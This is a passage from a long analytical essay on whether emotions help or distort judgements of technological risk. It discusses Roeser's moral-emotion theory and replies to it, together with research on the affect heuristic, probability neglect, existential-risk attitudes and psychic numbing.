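Hayenhjelm thinks the comparison with perception is most convincing when the whole situation is in view. Someone who sees a baby abandoned in the hot sun sees almost everything that matters. Decisions about risk are seldom like this, because the harm has not happened and the victims may be unknown or not yet born. People then react to a description, and its writer has already chosen what will stand out. Roeser answers that people can feel emotions about complex and distant situations too. She adds that reasoning also becomes less reliable in such cases,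 and that abstract thinking can lose sight of what an event would mean for the people involved. Both points are fair, but Roeser concedes that emotions would not be equally reliable in concrete and abstract cases. This is a considerable concession, because decisions about technological risk are seldom concrete.

Hayenhjelm also asks how anyone can tell a correct moral emotion from an incorrect one. If a shirt looks the wrong colour under a street lamp, its owner can check it in daylight. But two people may see the same punishment as cruelty and as justice because they hold different moral beliefs, and they have no comparable way to check who is right. Roeser relies on compassion to correct other emotions, and Hayenhjelm asks how we know that compassion is suited to this. The terrorism example supports her doubt, since compassion for the possible victims of an attack and compassion for the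 people whom security measures would harm can lead people to support opposite policies.

In reply, Roeser says that the standard is moral truth, which holds whatever anyone feels. People seek it with three fallible capacities: observation for the facts, logic for consistency, and emotion for what matters morally. When people disagree, they should explore each other's viewpoints, and even when they agree they should stay humble, because a whole group can be wrong. This explains what it would mean for an emotion to be correct, but it gives two people who still disagree after an honest discussion no way to find out which of them is right. Defenders of moral principles often have the same problem, so the objection is no reason to prefer principles to emotions, but it does weaken the comparison with colour vision.

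Hayenhjelm argues that one person with good judgement and the right emotions could supply all the moral insight a decision needs. In her view, the stronger reasons for including laypeople are democratic, because a decision is not legitimate unless the people it affects have a part in it. Roeser agrees that one person could supply this insight in theory, but says that in practice everyone misses something, and people with different stakes notice different things. She sees this as a further reason to include laypeople, in addition to the democratic one.

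Roeser also says in her reply that she has consistently claimed that emotions are important, not that they are necessary. But she had said in the 2012 chapter that people need moral emotions to grasp the justice and fairness of a risk, and she and Pesch had called risk emotions "necessary" for the same purpose. Even in the reply, she says that concrete moral judgements require emotions, though she now allows that whether emotions are a source of knowledge depends on the person and the circumstances.

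Nyholm (2020) makes a friendlier criticism. His paper, *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?*, starts with people in Arizona who threw rocks at self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. Companies were testing the cars on public roads without the residents' consent, and an experimental Uber car had already killed someone. One man said he did not want to be the companies' "real-world mistake". Nyholm thinks such people can learn something from their anger, and he separates two explanations of how. Emotions might make people aware of their own values, or people might use emotions to perceive moral facts that exist independently of anyone's attitudes.

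Nyholm argues that Roeser needs only the first explanation. If emotions reveal our values, and ethical reasoning should use the full range of our values, then we should consult our emotions. The claim that we perceive moral facts is unnecessary and weakens her case, because even many moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, deny that anyone perceives them. It is also of little use in an argument, since saying "I can perceive that this is wrong" gives an opponent no reason to agree.

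Roeser accepts that one can adopt the rest of her theory without moral realism, but she thinks realism strengthens it. She imagines a racist who argues coherently from the premise that people are not of equal worth. More argument may not change his mind, but compassion for the people he despises might. In her view he is mistaken, and has not merely overlooked one of his own values. This is a serious problem for Nyholm's simpler argument, because emotions can reveal bad values as clearly as good ones. A slave owner's dread of abolition, for example, revealed bad values. Still, one can say that the racist is wrong without supposing that anyone literally perceives this. Roeser herself stresses that perception is an analogy, and that moral truths depend on ordinary facts, which people have to establish by ordinary means.

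Roeser is an intuitionist, meaning she holds that people know some moral truths directly, without inferring them from other truths. Steinert's main question is why emotions should have a special place if some of these intuitions are purely rational. Roeser grants that purely rational intuitions may exist, but maintains that moral intuitions are typically emotional and that general principles develop from particular emotional experiences. She thinks someone who had never been in pain or pitied another person might accept that agony is bad without fully understanding why.

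Steinert also asked how people could improve their emotions, since anger and empathy can also contribute to cruelty. Roeser replied that schools and professional training should cultivate emotions along with reasoning. She agreed that art, which she recommends for this purpose in her book, can mislead people unless they encounter different perspectives and discuss their responses critically.

### Does an emotion need reasons of its own?

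Roeser's comparison with perception belongs to a wider debate about how emotions can justify beliefs. Milona (2023), reviewing Michael Brady's *Emotional Insight*, uses "perceptualism" for the view that emotions justify beliefs about value the way perceptual experiences justify beliefs about the physical world. Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet are two of its best-known defenders. *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* explains that, on this view, to be afraid of a dog is to experience it as dangerous. Tappolet points to several similarities between emotions and sense perceptions. Both have a distinctive feel, for example, and people can't directly control either.

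The most important objection for Roeser comes from Brady, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow. Someone who believes a wall is red can give as a reason that it looks red, and normally nobody will ask why it does. But if someone says a lion is dangerous "because I'm afraid of it", the natural reply is to ask what there is to be afraid of. According to a review of *Emotional Insight* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Brady holds that only the lion's claws, teeth and similar properties are evidence of danger. The fear is a stand-in that a person may use until those reasons are available. The same goes for Barendrecht, where "they decided before they asked us" explains why the plan was unfair and "I am indignant" does not.

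Brady still thinks emotions are valuable. According to the publisher's description at the bookseller Powell's, he holds that emotions capture people's attention and lead them to reassess the situation, which can help them understand it better. A frightened person, for example, looks harder at the lion. This view fits emotional deliberation better than the comparison with colour does, because Roeser and Pesch's moderator also asks people for the concerns behind their emotions, which would be unnecessary if the emotions were final reasons.

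*The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion* (Milona 2021) reports a related objection from Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni, who argue that emotions differ from perceptions because they have a "cognitive basis". A person has to see a dog, hear it or believe it is there before fearing it. Similarly, a resident's indignation about a plan depends on what the resident has heard about it. If a newspaper has reported the plan wrongly, the indignation will be wrong too, however good the resident's moral sense. Tappolet and Milona have both defended perceptualism against this argument. Whether or not their defence succeeds, the dependence on other information matters in practice for technological risk, since most people know these technologies only from reports.

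Fear that persists against a person's own judgement raises a different problem. A passenger may sincerely believe that a flight is safe and still be terrified. If fear included the belief that flying is dangerous, the passenger would hold two contradictory beliefs. Roeser's account of guilt has the same problem, because people sometimes feel guilty about an accident they know was not their fault. Perceptualists can explain such cases more easily. A straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight, and the flight may likewise seem dangerous to a passenger who knows it is safe.

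But we think there is something irrational about a fear that survives all the evidence, while we don't call people irrational for seeing a stick in water as bent. Tappolet counts this among the main objections to her own theory. One possible explanation is that people can influence their fears over time, through practice or therapy, but can't change how the stick looks. If so, fear is open to criticism in a way that vision is not, and people are partly responsible for how well their emotions fit the facts.

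Roeser and Pesch also suggest that people who remain worried after experts have presented the evidence may be worried about something it doesn't address, such as whether to trust the company. This is often plausible, and officials who hear the same complaint after every presentation should consider it. But it would be a mistake to explain every persistent fear this way. If every emotion that fits the facts counts as insight, and every emotion that resists them is interpreted as being about values, then no emotion could ever be wrong. A resident who claims to distrust the operator should be less worried when a trusted outsider takes over the monitoring. If the fear doesn't change at all, distrust was probably not the explanation.

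### Which version of the claim survives

The claim that people need emotions to know what is wrong with a risk is too strong, at least for policies that someone can describe in words. A calm auditor who reads that the ministers decided before consulting anyone can conclude that they treated the residents unfairly. Roeser's modest version is more defensible. Indignant people may notice an injustice that others have overlooked, sometimes before they can say what it is. Their indignation is then a reason to investigate, and a provisional reason to believe that something is wrong. Once they have investigated, their argument has to rest on what they found.

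How much weight the provisional reason deserves depends on the person. Harrison (2021), in *Affective justification*, argues that emotions can justify beliefs about value when they express a competence that the person has learned, and that reliability alone is not enough. A clairvoyant whose visions happened to come true would at first have no good reason to trust them, and the same would be true of someone whose reliable emotions came from nowhere.

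On that account, people's indignation about a procedure deserves more trust than their dread of a disaster. Most adults have often been ignored or overruled, and have sometimes found out later whether their anger was fair, but almost nobody has been able to learn this way from accidents that kill 50,000 people. A resident's anger at having no say over the rare-disaster plant may therefore come from long practice, while the same resident has had little experience to correct their sense of how terrible or how likely the accident would be.

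## How do feelings change people's estimates of risk and benefit?

Almost nobody has practice judging how likely or how terrible a reactor accident would be, so it matters what people base their estimates on. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, when Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues began asking people to rate long lists of hazards. In these psychometric studies, people rate each hazard's riskiness and its other qualities, such as whether exposure is voluntary. The researchers then look for the qualities that best predict the risk ratings.

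According to Slovic and colleagues, dread was the main predictor of how risky the public thought a hazard was and how willing people were to accept it. Experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths more closely.

These studies measured dread with a questionnaire, and the hazards that scored high were often also deadly, involuntary, unfair and hard to control. Peter Sandman, an expert on risk communication, combined these qualities in his "outrage model". Because dread and these other qualities tend to occur together, the ratings alone can't show whether someone calls nuclear power very risky because it frightens them or because nobody asked for their consent. To find out, researchers would have to change how people feel and see whether their judgements change too.

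### Why risk and benefit seem opposed

The early studies also found that people who rated a hazard as very risky usually rated it as not very beneficial, and the reverse. They saw smoking and food additives as risky and of little use, and vaccines and X-rays as useful and safe. This is puzzling if risk and benefit tend to rise together in the world, as Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argue in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. Very useful activities may be dangerous or safe, but societies usually ban activities that are both dangerous and useless. This is more an argument than a measurement, and cigarettes are an obvious exception.

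The affect heuristic is one explanation for why people who judge an activity's risk to be high tend to judge its benefits to be low. People asked about the risk of pesticides may rely on a general feeling for or against pesticides, judging the risk to be low if the feeling is good and high if it is bad. If they also judge the benefits by that feeling, their two answers will be opposed even though they have weighed neither risk nor benefit. The rival explanation is that people weigh both and, when asked about risk, subtract the benefits and report how bad the activity is on balance. Finucane and her colleagues ran two experiments to decide between these explanations.

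In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risk and benefit of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half could take as long as they liked. The others had 5.2 seconds for each rating. A clock on the screen counted down, and then the computer beeped until they answered. People in a hurry have less opportunity to subtract benefits from risks, so if the opposition between risk and benefit ratings came from careful weighing, time pressure should have weakened it.

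The inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit became stronger under time pressure, though the size of the change depends on the measure. Across the items, each student's ratings of risk and benefit had an average correlation of −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, where −1 would be perfect opposition and 0 no relation. That difference is weak evidence in such a small sample (p = 0.05 on a one-tailed test). The result is clearer when students are compared on a single item, to see whether those who saw more benefit than their classmates in alcohol, for example, also saw less risk in it. The average correlation was then −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. It was statistically significant for 13 of the 23 items under pressure, and for only two without. For nuclear power plants, it was not significant in either condition.

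The second experiment changed people's impressions directly. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. For example, one group read that nuclear power has a good safety record. Their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text hadn't discussed benefits.

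Individual students were less consistent than these averages suggest. The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction in only half of the 657 cases. In that half, the other rating moved as the theory predicts 45% of the time, about twice as often as it moved the opposite way (23%). It stayed the same 31% of the time.

### Replications, and what they leave open

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Texts about high risk lowered the average benefit rating by about one point out of ten, and texts about low risk raised it by 0.7. Texts about high benefit lowered the risk rating by 0.6, but texts about low benefit hardly changed it, although they did convince readers that the benefit was low.

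This exception is a problem for the theory, which implies that anything that makes people like a technology less should make it seem more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may not arouse much feeling. They also suggest that people may have some sense of how risk and benefit go together in the world, and know that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

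They also point out that neither their experiment nor the original showed that feelings caused the change. A reader who learns that nuclear power is safe could calmly infer that society will spend less on accidents and so gain more from it. Or people may use "risky" and "beneficial" as little more than words for bad and good. The experiments establish that information about either risk or benefit changes judgements of the other, while feelings remain a plausible explanation for the change.

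People tend to see riskier activities as less beneficial, and a wish to look consistent when rating both cannot explain this pattern. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, asked 575 young Swedish adults to rate 64 activities. One group rated only the risks, another only the benefits, and a third rated both. Across the activities, the correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.86 when different people gave the two ratings and −0.85 when the same people gave both.

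However, a correlation that strong is not evidence of bias, because someone who judged these activities perfectly would also produce a negative correlation. The list included taking ecstasy, shoplifting, reading and drinking water, and shoplifting really is both riskier and less beneficial than reading. The experiments with texts are better evidence of a mistake, because people in them changed a judgement after reading something that had little bearing on it.

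It is also unclear whether some people rely on the affect heuristic more than others. Skagerlund and colleagues gave 41 students a short test of cognitive reflection, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Those who did well were less inclined to treat risk and benefit as opposites, even after the researchers allowed for general intelligence. But *Affect Heuristic*, a conference poster by Nolte and Löckenhoff about 195 American adults, reports no such link. Each person did three tasks meant to reveal the heuristic, and people who relied on their feelings in one task were no more likely to do so in another. People who relied more on their feelings did not make larger errors either. The tasks involved different hazards, which may have hidden a common tendency, but for now there is little reason to divide the public into emotional and unemotional judges of risk.

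If feelings influence estimates in this way, they can hide a danger as well as exaggerate one. A campaign praising the cheap electricity from the rare-disaster plant might lead residents to think an accident less likely, though the price has no bearing on the reactor's safety. An engineer who is proud of the design could make the same mistake. Someone who could feel enthusiasm but not dread would tend to underestimate risks.

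### When probability stops mattering

Feelings may also change how much weight people give a probability they already know. Slovic and colleagues cite an argument by George Loewenstein and others that emotions respond more to the possibility of an outcome than to its probability. People imagine winning a lottery much the same way whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million. A resident pictures the same burning reactor even if engineers reduce the yearly chance of an accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, which lowers the expected deaths from five a year to 0.05. Sunstein named this tendency "probability neglect."

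In an early test, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) predicted that probability would matter less for "affect-rich" outcomes, which arouse strong feelings, than for affect-poor ones such as money. They expected that going from no chance to a small chance of an affect-rich prize would make a big difference, and that further increases would add little. They reported that people preferred an affect-poor prize when both prizes were certain, but the affect-rich prize when the chance of winning was small.

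FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to replicate this reversal. The Many Labs 2 project made that attempt in 2018 and found a very small effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.08). The test used attractive prizes, so it does not settle whether people neglect the probability of outcomes they fear.

Research on the "affect gap" gives better evidence about feared outcomes. The affect gap is the difference between how people choose when outcomes arouse strong feelings and how they choose when the outcomes are sums of money. In *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, Philips, Pachur and colleagues first asked 153 students in Belgium how much extra they would pay for a medicine to avoid each of 12 side effects, such as insomnia, dizziness and memory loss, that lasted about a week. The students then chose between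 pairs of medicines that might cause different side effects, and between pairs of gambles in which they might lose the sums they had named.

Suppose a student would pay €40 to avoid insomnia and €20 to avoid dizziness. One medicine has a 10% chance of causing insomnia, an expected loss of €4, and the other has a 60% chance of causing dizziness, an expected loss of €12. By expected value, the student should take the first medicine, but a student who considers only which side effect would be more upsetting will take the second.

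When the choice was about money, most students made decisions that best fitted expected value (81% of those told to hurry and 89% of the rest). When it was about side effects, about 61% of students in both groups made decisions that best fitted a rule that ignores probability and avoids whatever feels worse. Philips and colleagues used time pressure to test the idea that strong feelings use up attention and leave people too little for handling probabilities. If that were true, hurrying should have widened the gap between the two kinds of choice. Hurrying made no difference to the rules students followed, and the gap in how much they avoided risk narrowed slightly. The researchers speculate that people ignore probabilities because they want to avoid regret, and conclude that giving patients more time to decide would probably not help.

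Side effects also differ from money because they don't come with a number to multiply by the odds. But in an earlier study, the gap persisted when researchers printed each student's own prices next to the side effects. It is less clear how far the result extends to catastrophes. The choices were hypothetical, and these students valued avoiding the typical side effect at about €15. A catastrophe would arouse much stronger feelings, which might make people neglect the odds even more, but a real decision about one would also give them more reason to attend to the odds.

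Slovic and colleagues report a similar contrast for cancer. Toxicologists judged the risk from a cancer-causing chemical according to the dose, whereas the public was more likely to think that any exposure was quite risky. Slovic and colleagues attribute this difference to the public's stronger feelings about cancer. But toxicologists also know far more about doses, so training may explain some of the difference.

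### Fear and anger

The people at the Barendrecht meeting were angry as well as worried, and these two emotions may have opposite effects on estimates of risk. In 2000 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed that different emotions lead people to interpret events differently. In their account, frightened people feel that the future is uncertain and out of their control, so they expect more harm. Angry people feel sure of what is happening and able to influence it, so they expect less harm, much as happy people do. In 2001 Lerner and Keltner published four studies that applied this idea to risk. In the largest, of 601 students, the more fearful students were more pessimistic about their own futures, while the angrier students and the happier students were more optimistic.

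Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the four original studies in one survey of 780 Americans. They asked participants how prone they were to each emotion, and how likely they thought they were to experience events such as a heart attack compared with others of their age and sex. People prone to fear were clearly less optimistic (r = −0.39). People prone to anger were also slightly less optimistic (r = −0.15), which looks like the opposite of the prediction. But they tended to be prone to fear as well, so Lu and colleagues used regression to separate the two emotions.

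They found support for the theory for general optimism and for optimism about positive or ambiguous events. They found none for optimism about negative events or for willingness to gamble with lives in an imagined pandemic. The peer reviewers' recommendation at Peer Community in Registered Reports is titled *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, which is a fair description. The result is disappointing for understanding technological risk, because accidents are negative events.

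The replication also measured people's general temperament, which may not predict how being angry at two ministers for an afternoon affects an estimate of risk. Lerner and Keltner's fourth study did try to provoke emotions, but Lu and colleagues left replicating it to later research. If anger does lower estimates of risk, someone at such a meeting could be right that the ministers had treated the town unfairly and still underestimate the chance of a leak because of the same anger.

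### Sunstein, Slovic and Kahan

Sunstein, Slovic and the legal scholar Dan Kahan draw different conclusions from research of this kind. Sunstein thinks it shows that much public fear is mistaken. If people react to how vividly they can picture a harm and ignore how likely it is, a government that follows their fears will spend money on small dangers and neglect larger ones. He therefore wants experts who are insulated from public pressure to make such decisions.

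Slovic did much of the research that Sunstein's argument relies on, but he has a more favorable view of feelings than Sunstein does. He and his colleagues argue that intuition kept people alive long before anyone had a theory of probability, and that analysis cannot work properly without guidance from affect. They divide thought into two systems that depend on each other, and Roeser rejects this division. Slovic also finds legitimate concerns in the public's broader idea of risk.

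Slovic and his colleagues say that feelings mislead people in two main ways. Advertisers and others can manipulate feelings, and feelings don't respond accurately to some things, such as very large numbers of deaths (a failure known as psychic numbing). Slovic and Sunstein therefore agree about many of the mistakes, but they disagree about what remains once those mistakes are set aside and about whether experts should decide without the public.

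Kahan thinks people fear different things because they judge dangers in ways that fit their cultural values. Someone who distrusts big business may readily believe that a reactor is dangerous, while someone who admires industry may doubt it. Kahan and Slovic have written together, and their explanations are compatible. People's values may determine which technologies they like, and through the affect heuristic, that liking may then shape their estimates of risk and benefit. If Kahan is right, better statistics alone will not end a dispute about a reactor, because each side will doubt figures that conflict with its values.

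Sunstein's side has a good reply, which is that a reactor's chance of leaking does not depend on anyone's values. If a dislike of big business raises someone's estimate of that chance, their values have caused a factual error, which is still an error even if it is also cultural. Kahan's argument is stronger when people agree about the facts but disagree about which risks to accept. His argument also applies to experts, so insulating them from the public would not guarantee neutral estimates.

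### Telling error from value

The clearest evidence of error comes from cases where people respond differently to the same facts. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those told that such patients had a 20% chance of committing one. In related studies, the first wording brought to mind frightening images of violent patients, and the second a single person who was unlikely to hurt anyone. No value could justify the difference in decisions, since the patient and the danger were the same. The study shows that professionals make this kind of mistake too, though not which wording led to the better decision.

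People sometimes recognise the error themselves. In another experiment, people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl. Many preferred a bowl with 7 red beans among 100 to one with 1 among 10. They knew the odds were worse, but said they felt they had a better chance with more red beans. When a feeling conflicts with what someone knows about the odds, it is a poor guide to what they value.

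Most disputes about technology are less clear, because "risk" can mean how great a danger is or how acceptable it is. The students in Oregon rated nuclear power on a scale from not at all risky to very risky. Those who gave it a lower score after reading about its benefits may have thought accidents were less likely, which would be an error, or that the danger was more worth accepting, which would be reasonable. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people how many deaths they expect from a nuclear plant and, separately, whether they would accept it. If praise for the plant's cheap electricity makes people expect fewer deaths, their feelings have distorted their estimate.

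Researchers could test Slovic's interpretation by changing the moral features of a case while keeping the danger constant. Suppose residents learn that the rare-disaster plant will go ahead only if they vote for it, and that they will get a fair share of its electricity. Those who cared about consent and fairness should find the plant more acceptable, but should not expect fewer deaths. If residents' view of the plant doesn't change, it probably had little to do with consent or fairness.

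Researchers could also change only the probability. Someone may reasonably give great weight to the loss of a town, and the more weight they give it, the more they should be willing to pay to reduce the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. If they are indifferent to that reduction, probability neglect is a better explanation than concern for the town. One exception is a person who objects to any danger imposed without consent, however small. That person should drop the objection if the residents agree to the plant.

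Kahan's theory could be tested by giving the same accident record to two groups of people with opposed values. Half of each group would be told that the record came from a nuclear plant, and the other half that it came from an unfamiliar factory. If the groups agree about how often the factory fails but disagree about the nuclear plant, their values have affected how they read the evidence. If they agree about both and still disagree about whether to build a reactor, they differ in what they are willing to accept, and more accurate estimates will not settle the dispute.

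## Does imagining a catastrophe improve judgement of it?

Jonas held that people have a duty to picture the distant effects of technology, because he thought this would show them what they stood to lose. Someone who lives near a nuclear plant where disaster is unlikely may well get a better sense of how bad an accident would be by picturing the plant burning. But they may also come to think an accident is more likely, although picturing it provides no new evidence about the reactor. Either change would make them more worried, so researchers have to measure judgements of badness and likelihood separately.

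### How much worse is extinction than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and 99% than between 99% and 100%. Parfit thought the second difference was bigger, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

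Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater. Only 23% of these British participants thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no deaths to 80%. If only deaths count, the majority was right, because in a world of eight billion people the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. The minority's answer makes sense if something else matters too, such as the people who would have lived later.

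Other participants read altered versions. One included a short reminder to consider the long-term consequences, noting that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but would have no future after extinction. In another, survivors' descendants would live in a utopia without war, crime or depression. In a third, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and in a fourth, it made people sterile instead of killing them. This table gives the share of each group who thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse.

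| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries, though it told people little they couldn't have worked out for themselves. This is good evidence that people overlook part of a loss until something directs their attention to it. It is weaker evidence for Jonas's method, because participants read an explanation and were not asked to imagine anything or summon a feeling. Some may also have given the answer the reminder seemed to suggest. The utopia version changes the size of the loss as well as people's attention to it,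 since losing a wonderful future is worse than losing an ordinary one.

Schubert and his colleagues think so few people found extinction uniquely bad without a prompt partly because strong sympathy for the victims keeps attention on those who die at once. They designed the zebra and sterility versions to weaken this sympathy, and the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad rose, although the rise for sterility among Americans was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). If they are right, vividly imagining people dying could distract from the larger loss. But sterility also does less immediate harm than death, so someone who compared the harms without emotion could change their answer in the same way.

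People who did better on a test of cognitive reflection were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Calm reflection may therefore help people recognise the loss of the future at least as well as emotion does.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) again asked whether extinction would be bad, but did not repeat the comparison with near-extinction. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said yes. Schubert and his colleagues had found 78% in the United States, but had not offered "neither good nor bad" as an answer.

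Coleman and colleagues also tried to make the scale of extinction clearer. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This comparison lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, which suggests it helped people appreciate the stakes. But when the two groups had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and causes such as healthcare and education, their preferences hardly differed. People can evidently revise their view of how bad a catastrophe would be without changing what they want done about it, perhaps because they think people who need help now should come first.

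### Imagining an event can make it seem likelier

Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did (Carroll, 1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*). In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's wins and losses did not differ.

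Carroll attributes the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Earlier researchers had asked people to explain a hypothetical event, and thought it then seemed more likely because people had come up with causes for it. But the students in Carroll's study gave similar predictions whether they explained the event or only imagined it, so imagining an event seems to be enough to make people think it more likely.

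The football experiment also suggests that imagining an outcome affects some estimates less than others. Perhaps the students worked out the number of wins from what they knew about the team, but relied on a general impression to judge the chance of an invitation. If so, an engineer who calculates the chance of an accident from the failure rates of valves and pumps is somewhat less susceptible than a resident who relies on an impression.

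Later studies have mostly had similar results. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* (2015), participants rated future events they had imagined many times as more plausible than events they had imagined less often (2.93 versus 2.60). The difference is modest, and an event can be plausible without being probable. *Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy*, a 2013 review, describes a parallel effect for the past: people who imagine an event become more inclined to think it happened to them.

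*The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies* (Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception. Some of the 187 students in the study repeatedly imagined achieving their most important goals, but this did not make them think success was more likely. They may already have thought about their goals so much that a few more minutes made no difference. Few people have thought that much about a reactor accident, so imagining one could have a larger effect. However, none of these experiments asked people to imagine a catastrophe.

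How easily people can imagine something also affects how they treat small probabilities. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors considered a murder case where the defendant said a DNA match was a coincidence. The results suggested that jurors took this claim more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

By the same reasoning, people should underestimate dangers that are hard to imagine. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* (2026) points out that unprecedented futures demand more imagination than familiar sequences of events. If residents have never been able to picture how the reactor might fail, they may think an accident less likely than the evidence suggests. Picturing one could then raise their estimate and bring it closer to the truth, though only evidence about the reactor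 can show whether it has.

A distorted estimate of how likely an accident is does not hinder Jonas's search for principles, but it matters once someone has to decide about the plant. That person could settle on an estimate before imagining the accident. They could also imagine the likelier outcome, in which the plant runs for forty years and kills nobody. Carroll's students tended to expect whichever victory they had imagined, so imagining both outcomes might cancel some of the effect.

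### How feeling grows with the number of deaths

Someone who pictures a catastrophe accurately may still not feel it in proportion to its size, an effect called psychic numbing. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term to describe Hiroshima survivors who very quickly stopped feeling, which helped them cope. Psychologists have since studied a less extreme insensitivity in people who only read about deaths. Each additional death affects these readers less when many others have died, much as a lamp that brightens a dark room makes little difference in sunlight.

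In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked 54 students to compare aid programmes for Rwandan refugees with other government projects. One programme would save 4,500 lives in a camp of 11,000 people, and another would save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. The students preferred the programme for the small camp. Asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives there, although nearly all of them knew both programmes would save the same number.

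In the next study, students decided whether a small country should send a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They sent it to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time. They were as reluctant to help large camps that already had most of the water they needed as large camps with little other aid. Fear of riots over scarce water, or of disease spreading faster in a large camp, could have made this reluctance reasonable, but it doesn't seem to explain it, because those dangers should have been worst in the large camps with little aid.

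In the third study, 165 students said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds of them required more lives saved when the disease was more common. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. By this standard, a treatment that saved 50,000 people from the more common disease would not deserve the money. Most of the other students required the same number of lives saved for every disease, and their median answer was 100.

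The same students made far fewer such mistakes when they saw three treatments side by side, with the fall in deaths from each. Only about 16% then ranked the treatments by the proportion of patients saved. This suggests that people can often correct for numbing when the numbers are presented in a way that makes them easy to compare.

Psychologists describe this insensitivity with a curve on which the perceived size of a death toll is proportional to the number of deaths raised to some power. If the exponent is below 1, each further death adds less than the one before. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite experiments on the death tolls of wars that found an exponent of 0.32, which means a war with nine times as many deaths seems only about twice as large. (They say three times, but that would need an exponent of 0.5.) When participants saw the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent was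 0.99, so perceived size was almost proportional to the actual number of deaths.

On this curve, 50,000 deaths at one power plant seem only 19 times as bad as five at the other. Someone who multiplied that figure by the 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident would give the rare-disaster plant about a five-hundredth of the weight of the steady-toll plant, although their expected deaths are equal. This may help explain why people chose the more catastrophic option in most of the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed.

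The distortion is much greater for the whole of humanity. Eight billion deaths would seem only about 1,500 times as bad as one, and the deaths of 80% of humanity would seem 93% as bad as the deaths of everyone. A person who judged extinction this way would give little weight to the last 1.6 billion deaths, let alone to the generations that would never exist. These figures are only extrapolations from the curve, because the war experiments did not involve billions of deaths.

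The curve might come from comparison rather than feeling. An article from the British Academy proposes that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most fatal events kill very few people, so people have many small tolls to compare it with and few large ones. On this account, people in a country used to mass deaths should respond differently from people in Britain. Someone who felt no dread could also make the same mistake if they relied on the same comparisons.

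### From one victim to two

In some experiments, concern falls as victims are added, rather than just rising more slowly. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues showed Swedish students photographs and descriptions of a seven-year-old girl, a nine-year-old boy, or both, and asked how much they would donate. On average, students offered 37.7 kronor to one child and 26.3 to the two together. When other students gave real money, the gap was much smaller (24.5 against 21.5 kronor) and was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test.

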